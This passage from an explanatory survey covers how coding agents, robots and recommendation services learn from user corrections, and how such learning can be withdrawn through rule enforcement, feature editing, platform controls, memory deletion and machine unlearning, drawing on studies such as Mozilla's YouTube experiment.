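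The two middle columns come from an ablation in which the agent received TellOnce's rules without any checking. On ClawArena, checking and revision cut violations by 15 to 16 points for every model. The models differed in how well they followed the same rules as plain text. Luna and Sol did much better with these rules than with PGMem, while Haiku barely improved, so almost all of Haiku's gain came from checking. On MemoryArena, most of the improvement came from the text alone, and checking added less than three points.

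On ClawArena, most of the benefit of checking came before the last step, which asked for a final revision of the finished answer. That revision reduced violations by only 2 to 5 points.

The results may somewhat overstate how well TellOnce works. One model, GPT-6 Luna, ran the checks inside TellOnce, simulated the users and judged the violations at the end. The final judging was blind to which system had produced each answer. But TellOnce's agents could revise their work until it passed the same model's checks, and the checker and the judge might miss the same violations. TellOnce also used extra computation, and the researchers did not give the other systems an equal amount.

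The simulated users reproduced the timing of real corrections reasonably well, but the content less so. In a comparison with records from five real researchers, the simulator issued a correction at 95% of the moments when the researcher had done so and issued none at 94% of the others. However, it produced the researcher's actual complaint only 67% of the time.

The installable version of TellOnce also differs from the one in these tests. In Claude Code, for example, the plugin can block a reply that fails a simple programmed check, but when a language model finds a violation, it only issues an alert that the agent sees later.

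In another test, the simulated user gave general help with programming tasks instead of expressing personal preferences. After learning from 60 tasks, Sol scored 38.6 on its first attempts at 49 new ones, compared with 37.0 without TellOnce, and Luna scored 38.2, compared with 36.4. These gains are much smaller than the effect on preferences, perhaps because advice on fixing one program seldom applies to another.

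### Zoro makes the agent prove each rule

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that developers have already written. Its system, Zoro, attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan for a task. The user can mark a rule as advice, as needing evidence, or as needing both evidence and a test. The agent can't move on to the next step until it has submitted evidence for the rules that require it.

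In one example, a developer's rule requires any change to a database to also update the existing records. The agent adds a new field and tries to mark the step as complete. Zoro blocks this and identifies the rule that the agent hasn't shown it followed. The agent then writes the update, tests it and submits the result.

Ma and colleagues tested nine programming tasks once under each of four conditions. Agents followed 51% of the rules when these were only in an instruction file, 68% when Zoro also wrote them into the plan, and 80% when the agent had to prove it had followed them. Compliance rose most, from 35% to 87%, for rules about how to go about the work, such as asking before a risky step. It rose from 59% to 75% for rules about the code itself, which the agent can often pick up from existing code. Enforcing the rules this way took about four times as many tokens, the units of text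 that determine what a model costs to run.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on ClawArena, Zoro did little better than having no memory, with violations on 99% to 100% of questions. The result is a poor guide to how well Zoro works when used as intended, with a developer choosing which rules to enforce and reviewing the evidence.

Ma and colleagues tested Zoro with twelve experienced programmers. Each completed two tasks, and seven of the programmers worked on their own projects. When a rule went wrong, they added a note to the evidence, and Zoro proposed new wording that they could accept, edit or reject. One participant had forbidden the agent to expose personal information, so it left out a customer ID number that she needed. She then added a list of what counted as personal.

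Participants reused 56 rules in the second task. Thirteen of these had failed in the first task and been reworded, and 12 of them then worked. The study had no comparison group that kept the old wording, and the second task differed from the first, so some of the reworded rules might have worked without rewording. The result is still rare evidence that real users can repair a rule after seeing it fail.

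Some participants also stopped enforcing rules that the agent had followed once. This saves effort, but one success is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rule on the next task. The proof is limited because the agent itself supplies it, and Ma and colleagues warn that people who trust it too much may gain false confidence.

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) reports a study of agent memory in which 19 people worked with an agent over three sessions. With memory, the agent followed preferences better and conversations took fewer turns, but it was still difficult to carry preferences from one kind of work to another, such as from writing to coding. The participants adopted preferences for the study, so the results don't show how people notice and express their own.

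Someone who can't program could still give TellOnce many of its corrections, because these are ordinary sentences. The same person would find it harder to review Zoro's evidence, which is largely code and test results, and would need to see a rule's effect in another form, such as a list of the files the agent deleted.

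## Robots that receive one correction after another

A robot that trains a neural network on each new lesson can lose what it learned from earlier ones, unlike a coding agent that keeps a list of written rules.

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 students taught a real robot to recognise household objects, five in each of five sessions. The robot then had to point to objects the students named. Robots that trained only on the newest objects got about 50% right in the first session and about 25% in the last three. Robots that stored separate reference points for each object stayed near 50%. Robots that kept every picture and retrained on all of them did best at first, at about 60%, but fell to about 45% from the third session on. Students rated the robot as less trustworthy, competent and usable when it forgot. They chose which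 objects to test, and some tested mainly new ones, which hid part of the forgetting.

Storing corrections separately works well for object names, because the name of a cup seldom conflicts with the name of a stapler. Corrections about movement can conflict. For example, a robot can follow both "go near the bowl" and "keep away from the laptop" unless the bowl is next to the laptop.

### A score for possible movements

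FLEX, a system that Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, describe, uses typed corrections to change which aspects of a task affect a robot's behaviour. It works with a learned reward, which is a score for possible movements. The robot picks the movement with the highest score:

score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

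A feature is a number that describes the movement, and its weight w determines how much the feature counts. In FLEX's sample code for a robot arm, a distance feature measures how far the arm is inside a margin around an object at 21 moments and adds up the results. If the arm stays outside the margin, the feature is zero.

Suppose the robot is carrying coffee. The laptop feature has a weight of −2, and the bowl feature has a weight of +3 because the user once asked the robot to go near the bowl. The bowl is now next to the laptop.

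| Movement | Laptop feature | Bowl feature | Score with both | Score without the bowl feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 2 | 2 | −4 + 6 = 2 | −4 |
| Around the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both features, the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Removing the bowl feature makes it go around.

FLEX uses words to determine the features and demonstrations to set their weights. A common way to set the weights is to assume that people are more likely to demonstrate movements with higher scores, as *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does for a related system. The probability of a movement is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose only these two movements are possible and only the laptop feature counts. If three of the user's four demonstrations go around the laptop, the best-fitting weight is about −0.55, which gives the detour a probability of 75%. More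 demonstrations of the detour would make the weight more negative.

Because of this division of labour, some natural corrections have less effect than the user intends. A user who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" is asking for a stronger weight, but FLEX ignores that part of the request. Demonstrating a wider detour might not help either, because in the sample code every path outside the margin has a value of zero.

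### Adding, generalising and masking

After each correction, FLEX gives a language model the original instruction, all the corrections so far, a description of the scene and the current list of features. The model can then edit the list in three ways:

- Add: it proposes at most one new feature and writes the code to compute it.
- Generalise: it states the purpose of the correction in a sentence or two, then broadens existing features to match, for example from "laptop" to "electronics".
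- Mask: it considers each feature separately and drops those the robot doesn't need.

Lee and colleagues designed a five-stage sequence in which the objects on the table change and each edit is needed at some point. The user wants to keep coffee away from all electronic devices.

| Stage | On the table | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake) | Add the bowl |
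| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | The phone without the laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Broaden the laptop feature to electronics |

In stage 4, the robot avoids the phone only because the laptop is in the same place. A user watching the movement has no reason to object until someone removes the laptop. A list of the robot's features would have revealed the problem a stage earlier.

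The correction in stage 3 withdraws the one in stage 1 but does not delete it. Both corrections remain in the history that the language model receives with every later correction. Keeping the bowl feature out therefore depends on the model continuing to interpret both correctly.

### Does FLEX keep the earlier lessons?

Lee and colleagues measured normalised reward, which scores how well the robot's movement matches the user's true preference, with 1 as the best score. They compared FLEX with three other methods. ALGAE, from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), only adds features. MFE lists every feature in the scene that the language model identifies as relevant, then masks some of them. USF prompts the model to rewrite the whole list in one step.

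The first test used seven simple navigation problems that covered every combination of the three edits. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on all of them. On the problem that required all three edits, it scored 0.99, against 0.83 for MFE, 0.78 for USF and 0.69 for ALGAE. USF was erratic, scoring 0.64 when it only had to add a feature but 0.99 when it had to add one and mask another.

The individual edits were less reliable than these scores suggest. In separate trials, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, FLEX would process five corrections without an error only about 39% of the time. Many of the errors probably do little harm, since training can give a useless feature a weight near zero and a later masking step can remove it.

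The second test used the five-stage sequence on a simulated arm, and two similar ones in which the robot had to keep a lit candle away from flammable objects and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. After each stage, the researchers tested the learned features on all five stages, so a drop on an earlier stage would indicate forgetting. FLEX learned the preference after one or two corrections and continued to score high as more arrived. The other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features and fitted the latest arrangement of objects too closely.

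FLEX's early success suggests that it often generalised long before stage 5, perhaps as soon as the user mentioned the laptop. Generalising this early helps if the user wants to protect all electronics, but it is a mistake if the phone is waterproof and the user only cares about the laptop. Amin and colleagues warn that language models can vary unpredictably in how broadly they interpret a person's intent. In one of their examples, a user packs a paintbrush. The robot should also pack modelling clay if the intent is "pack art supplies", but leave the clay behind if the intent is "set aside painting supplies".

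### Twelve people teach an assigned preference

Lee and colleagues then recruited 12 people from a university, five of whom reported little or no familiarity with robots. After a ten-minute tutorial, each person used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE, each on a different one of the three carrying tasks. At each of a task's five stages, participants watched the robot's current movement and a goal movement that satisfied the assigned preference, then typed a correction. The study used a simulated robot because some of the comparison methods made the arm move erratically.

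Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding what they wanted and leaving other behaviour intact. They rated FLEX significantly higher than MFE only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm. FLEX learned the assigned preference by the end of the sequence, while the other methods again got worse. This shows that FLEX can use imprecise wording from real people. But the participants supplied only the words, so the study doesn't show whether novices could give demonstrations that set the weights well.

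The assigned preferences made the task easier in two ways. Participants could compare the robot's movement with a correct one, whereas someone at home has to notice the problem without that help and may not yet know what they want. The preferences were also common sense, so a language model could have guessed much of what the user meant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which users most need to teach. The study also does not show what happens when people change their minds.

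### Remembering a case or learning a rule

Generalising a feature extends one correction to many objects. A system can also store the correction as a narrow case, such as "use this part instead of that one". An experiment from August 2026 compared such cases with general rules, using a simulated agent that assembled toy trucks from 22 types of part. The agent began without knowing all the parts or which combinations were allowed, and a teacher interrupted it when it made a mistake.

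| Condition | What the agent could learn from | Mistakes over 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without part names | Demonstrations and individual corrections | By far the most |
| Part names only | Names such as "dumper" | Fewer |
| Part names and cases | Names and individual corrections | About the same as names only |
| Part names and rules | Names and general statements from the teacher | Fewest |

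The agents in the three conditions with part names recognised parts about equally well, so the rules helped by improving the agents' plans. The teacher followed a fixed protocol and was almost certainly a program, because four conditions with 30 sets of 40 tasks each make 4,800 assemblies. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do with good rules, but not whether ordinary users would give such rules.

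One rule was that all fenders on a fire truck must be red. Fenders come in eight types and five colours, so this rule excludes 32 combinations. Replacing a blue front-left fender with a red one in a single case might exclude only one combination.

A general rule that is wrong also affects many cases. The agent's planner treats statements about "all" parts as absolute. If the teacher said "all" but meant only the front fenders, the agent would also reject 16 acceptable combinations at the back of every fire truck. Statements that a truck "has" a certain part are less strict, because the planner can accept a plan without the part and ask the user about it. All the rules in the experiment were correct, so the results include the benefits of general rules but not the harm from mistaken ones.

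A case is also easier to withdraw than a rule. Deleting the case about the blue fender affects one combination, while deleting the fender rule allows all 32 combinations again, including those the user still wants to exclude. Someone who wants to permit white rear fenders would do better to add an exception to the rule, as the coding system TellOnce does.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested lasting rules with people and a real robot arm. Its system, ARCHITECT, uses a language model to write the robot's program. When a user types a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top", ARCHITECT stores it as a short rule or piece of code, then gives the model everything stored so far before the model writes the next program.

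Six people taught the arm to place a cup upright on a table, then asked it to place a box upright on a shelf. On the second task, they needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial when the arm had the rules from their own first session, and 4.67 when it started without any rules. Without corrections, the arm succeeded at the second task for four of the six people when it had the stored rules and for none when it didn't.

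All three people who had given at least two corrections on the first task succeeded this way, compared with one of the three who had given a single correction. Some of that difference was luck. If the gripper happened to get a good hold during the first task, the user had nothing to correct, so ARCHITECT stored no rule to use if the gripper slipped later. Chen and colleagues did not test what happens when a stored rule is wrong for the new task.

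### Removing one person's corrections after training

Once corrections have trained a policy, they are much harder to remove than a stored case or rule, especially when several people teach the same robot. Pathak and Krishna simulated a robot that three scripted users corrected in turn, then tried to remove one user's influence (*Who Taught the Robot That?*, 2026). For comparison, they reran the whole history without that user to see what the robot would otherwise have learned.

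Whether one user's influence could be removed depended on how users gave corrections. When users took full control of the robot to correct it, Pathak and Krishna could remove one user's influence by returning to the policy from before that user's first session and repeating the other users' later sessions in their original order. The result matched the comparison robot as closely as random variation in training allowed. Deleting the user's data and retraining once on the rest, all mixed together, did not produce a matching robot, because it lost the order of the sessions.

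When the users only nudged the robot, no method fully worked. A nudge mixes the user's choice with the robot's own action:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's choice,

where α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose Ann has taught the robot to aim for a height of 0, while Ben wants 10. With α at 0.3, Ben's correction records a height of 3. Without Ann, the robot might have aimed for 5, and the same nudge would have recorded 6.5. Deleting Ann's corrections leaves her influence in Ben's.

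Training a robot further with other users doesn't necessarily remove the influence of a user who has left. In one test, the robot used a departed user's preferred route 66 percentage points more often than it should have. After eight more rounds of training with users who all preferred the other route, the excess was still 10 points, because each round reused the departed user's old corrections. Deleting those corrections from the stored data reduced the excess to 1 point.

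## Withdrawing what a service has already learned

Someone who watches one woodworking video out of curiosity may find YouTube's homepage full of lathe videos the next day. The user taught the service something without meaning to and may now want to withdraw it.

Withdrawing a watched video from a recommendation service can mean three things. The service can remove the record, so the video disappears from the user's history. It can remove the record's influence, so the recommendations become what they would have been if the user had never watched the video. Or it can keep the record and add an instruction to ignore it or to avoid similar videos. For a small policy like the one that drives InterPReT's racing car, deleting a demonstration and retraining removes both the record and its influence. In a large service, one can be removed without the other.

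### Watching as teaching

YouTube chooses homepage videos based mainly on the user's watch history, and picks the next video based mainly on the one that is playing. It also uses searches, subscriptions, likes and dislikes. Every video watched therefore acts as an example, even if the user disliked it or stopped paying attention.

Deliberate negative feedback is much rarer. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that only about 29% of 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, gave negative feedback on even one video during data collection.

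These accidental examples also affect recommendations beyond the channels a person has watched. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts each watch 40 videos on one of four topics, for up to half an hour per video. The topics' share of the top homepage recommendations rose from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. For left-wing politics, 26% of all recommendations were on the topic but came from channels the account had never watched, and only 2% came from channels it had, so blocking the watched channels would have left most of the topic in place.

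### What the controls are for

YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* describes several ways to correct the homepage. Removing a video from the watch history deletes the record, but an earlier version of the page said only that this "may reduce the chance of similar recommendations". Disliking a video or marking it "Not interested" adds a negative example. Users who choose "Not interested" can also give a reason, either "I don't like the video" or "I've already watched the video", and the second isn't evidence against the topic. "Don't recommend channel" is closer to a rule, since it specifies what YouTube should leave out.

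Only the first of these controls removes anything. Someone who marks ten woodworking videos "Not interested" still has the original video in their history, and YouTube also has ten records of what they rejected. Users can clear that feedback through their Google account, but the instructions describe deleting all of it at once, which is little help to someone who wants to undo a single click.

### Mozilla's experiment

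*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study, is the largest test of these controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and randomly assigned them to one of six groups. The button sent YouTube a different signal in each of four groups: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the history. In the control group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no extra button.

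Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. About 6,100 of them rejected a total of 30,314 videos. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards, and counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar.

The table gives Mozilla's figures for the share of bad recommendations each control prevented compared with the dummy button. The last column comes from Liu, Wu and Resnick's automated accounts, which then tried to get rid of their topic.

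| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage (automated accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% for videos already watched, −30% for new recommendations |
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |

In Mozilla's experiment, then, even the best control let through more than half of what it should have stopped.

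In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. That sounds like a small problem, but it is a share of pairs and not of recommendations. Suppose someone has rejected ten videos. The next 100 recommendations form 1,000 pairs, of which 23 would be bad at that rate. If each bad pair involved a different recommendation, nearly a quarter of what the person saw would resemble something they had rejected. Preventing 43% of these would leave 13. (This is only an illustration, because the 43% comes from a sample of pairs with an unusually high share of bad ones.)

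Mozilla also found that the controls worked somewhat better on the homepage than in the sidebar next to a playing video. Their effect did not change significantly as the weeks passed.

### How similar is too similar?

These results depend on what counts as similar. Mozilla hired 24 graduate students at the University of Exeter to compare 44,434 pairs, using a written policy whose criteria included shared subject matter, shared political opinions and the same type of undesirable content. They judged 22% of the pairs bad and were unsure about 3%. For most of that work, Mozilla chose pairs that a preliminary model had rated anywhere from very unlikely to very likely to be similar, so the sample is not typical of what people see.

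A language model trained on these judgements then used the videos' titles, descriptions, transcripts and channels to estimate similarity for the rest of the 163 million pairs. Mozilla reports an accuracy of about 93%. A 7% error rate is high when the thing being measured occurs in 2.3% of pairs, although the model probably made fewer mistakes on everyday pairs, most of which are obviously unrelated. Mozilla concluded that the model was not quite accurate enough to detect subtle differences in recommendation patterns, so the percentages in the table are based on the students' judgements.

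People may also still want videos similar to one they rejected. In one of Mozilla's examples, a person rejected a video about horror films with twist endings, and YouTube later recommended one about scary opening scenes from the same channel. That person may have wanted no more horror, or may have already watched the first video. Some of the "bad" recommendations were therefore probably fine. Random assignment should spread this problem about equally across the groups, so it doesn't explain why one control worked better than another.

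People in every group, including the control group, could still use YouTube's own buttons. This would tend to make the controls look less effective than they are.

In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, and objected that Mozilla had not taken account of how the system works. Her point about topics is fair, because Mozilla's measure treats any later similar video as a failure, and a single click on "Not interested" is weak evidence that someone wants to block a subject permanently.

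The reply is less convincing for "Don't recommend channel", whose meaning is fairly obvious. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. In the group whose button blocked the channel, the figure was still about 0.1%. Some of these people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain all the cases.

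### Why the automated accounts did better

"Not interested" ranked last in Mozilla's experiment, at 11%, and first in the one by Liu, Wu and Resnick, at 88%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two experiments were designed to answer different questions.

Each automated account used one control 40 times in a row against one topic and did nothing else, and the researchers immediately checked its top ten homepage recommendations. Mozilla's volunteers each rejected about five videos, on any subject, and kept watching YouTube as usual for weeks or months. The automated accounts show what a determined user can achieve in one sitting, while Mozilla's figures are closer to what an ordinary user gets from an occasional click.

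The accounts deleted about as many videos from their watch history as they had watched, nearly clearing it. This brought left-wing politics and the alt-right down to 0% of the homepage, but antitheism still filled 24%, compared with 11% before the accounts had watched anything. Each figure is based on only 50 recommendations, so the remaining antitheism could be partly noise.

None of the controls had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. This fits YouTube's account that the playing video is the main signal for those recommendations. A user who has cleared a topic from the homepage and then opens one video on it will see more of that topic in the sidebar.

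In a survey by the same researchers, weighted to represent adult YouTube users in the US, 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but those who had used it to remove unwanted recommendations rated it the least effective. Among all but the heaviest users, Mozilla's more visible button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 clicks per 1,000 videos watched.

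### Newer audits and newer controls

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok by copying one automated account's viewing history to several others, then having the accounts behave differently. Some skipped every video on a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), while others marked those videos "Not interested". Both actions reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed. "Not interested" usually reduced it more, although TikTok hides the option in the share menu or behind a long press.

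Some accounts then began watching the topic again, and many soon had feeds dominated by it, which Kaplan and colleagues call a relapse. Relapses were more common with cooking and fitness than with sports betting. They are defined by comparison with accounts that kept showing disinterest, so a relapse doesn't show whether TikTok had retained the old interest or learned it again from the new viewing. Comparing the relapsing accounts with new accounts that start watching the topic for the first time would help. If the topic came to dominate the old accounts' feeds faster, some influence of the withdrawn examples must have remained.

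Official audits are less informative. EU law requires large platforms to pay for independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes YouTube's auditors as saying that they compared recommendations before and after changing the user's options and found that the options had an influence. Mozilla had also found an influence, but its size remains an open question. TikTok's auditors could not get enough evidence to confirm that its options had worked throughout the period.

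In June 2026, YouTube began replacing the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with "Not interested" (Tubefilter, 2026). YouTube explained that a dislike could mean anything from poor audio to a matter of taste. That is a good reason to drop the label, but Mozilla found almost no difference between the two buttons, and neither experiment tested Shorts.

In September YouTube announced Custom Feeds, which let people in the US describe what they want in a prompt and save several feeds for different interests. Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, suggests that the biggest benefit may be keeping a passing interest out of the main recommendations. But YouTube says that in the experimental version, videos watched in a custom feed still enter the ordinary watch history and may influence the homepage. A user who deletes a prompt about woodworking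 could therefore still be recommended woodworking videos.

### Deleting what an assistant remembers

AI assistants that remember their users have a version of the same problem, because one remark can end up in several places. Suppose a user tells an assistant about a knee operation. Besides keeping the conversation, the assistant may save a memory, "recovering from knee surgery", and a summary drawn from many conversations may mention that the user prefers gentle exercise. Deleting the saved memory leaves the conversation, and deleting both leaves the summary until the assistant rebuilds it from what remains.

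In 2025, OpenAI's help pages warned ChatGPT users that deleting a chat did not delete memories saved from it. To remove a fact completely, a user had to delete both the memory and the chats where they had mentioned it. OpenAI could also keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days. For several months of 2025, a court order in a copyright case required the company to keep chats that users had deleted, so a service is not always free to delete even the record.

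Deleting a memory changes what the assistant reads before it answers, but it does not change the weights of models trained on the user's conversations. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it explained that users who switched off training would keep their chats out of future training runs, but that the data would stay in models already trained and in runs already under way.

A user can check the first part by opening a new chat and asking for an exercise plan without mentioning the knee. If the plan avoids running, some trace of the operation may remain, though one cautious plan is weak evidence. Typing "ignore my knee operation" is weaker than deletion, because it puts the operation back into the text the model reads and relies on the model to follow the instruction. Explicitly retracting a rule in TellOnce, by contrast, changes the stored rule itself.

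### Why trained weights are hard to clean

CueFlik could undo an example because the same examples always gave the same ranking. Undoing one is harder in a large neural network because each training example slightly shifts many weights, and each shift depends on the ones before it. The information about the knee operation is therefore not stored in any single weight.

The sure way to remove an example's influence is to delete it and train again from the start. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to get an exact result with less computation. They divide the training data into separate shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' answers by majority vote. An example in one shard can't affect the other models, so only one model has to be retrained when it is deleted. They also feed each shard to its model in stages and save the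 model after each stage, so retraining can start from the last version saved before the deleted example was added.

Suppose training on all the data takes 100 hours, training time is proportional to the amount of data, and the data is split into 20 equal shards with ten stages each.

| What has to be removed | What the service retrains | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One example, undivided model | Everything | 100 |
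| One example, 20 shards | One shard | 5 |
| One example, 20 shards with saved stages | The later stages of one shard, on average | 3.5 |
| 20 examples at once, placed at random | About 13 whole shards | 64 |

The saved stages help less than one might expect because each stage trains on all the data introduced so far, which makes the late stages the longest. The last row shows how quickly the advantage shrinks when requests arrive together. It would disappear if one user's thousand videos were scattered across all 20 shards, so a service would do better to keep each person's data in one shard.

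In tests, Bourtoule and colleagues' method removed data 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a set of shopping records, 2.45 times faster for pictures of house numbers, and 1.36 times faster for a harder image task. Dividing the data also reduces accuracy, since each model learns from only a fraction of the examples. The method is therefore poorly suited to large language models, which get much of their ability from training on all the data together.

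Approximate methods adjust the existing model's weights until it stops producing the unwanted material, while trying to preserve the rest of its behaviour. They take far less computation than retraining, but the removal may not last.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning by rounding the models' weights, a routine way to make a model smaller. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models still had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After the weights were rounded to four bits each, they had 83%. This happens because these methods change the weights very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding to one decimal place undoes the change, because both values become 0.5.

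Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. They could not have learned those answers from the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights, apparently suppressed rather than removed.
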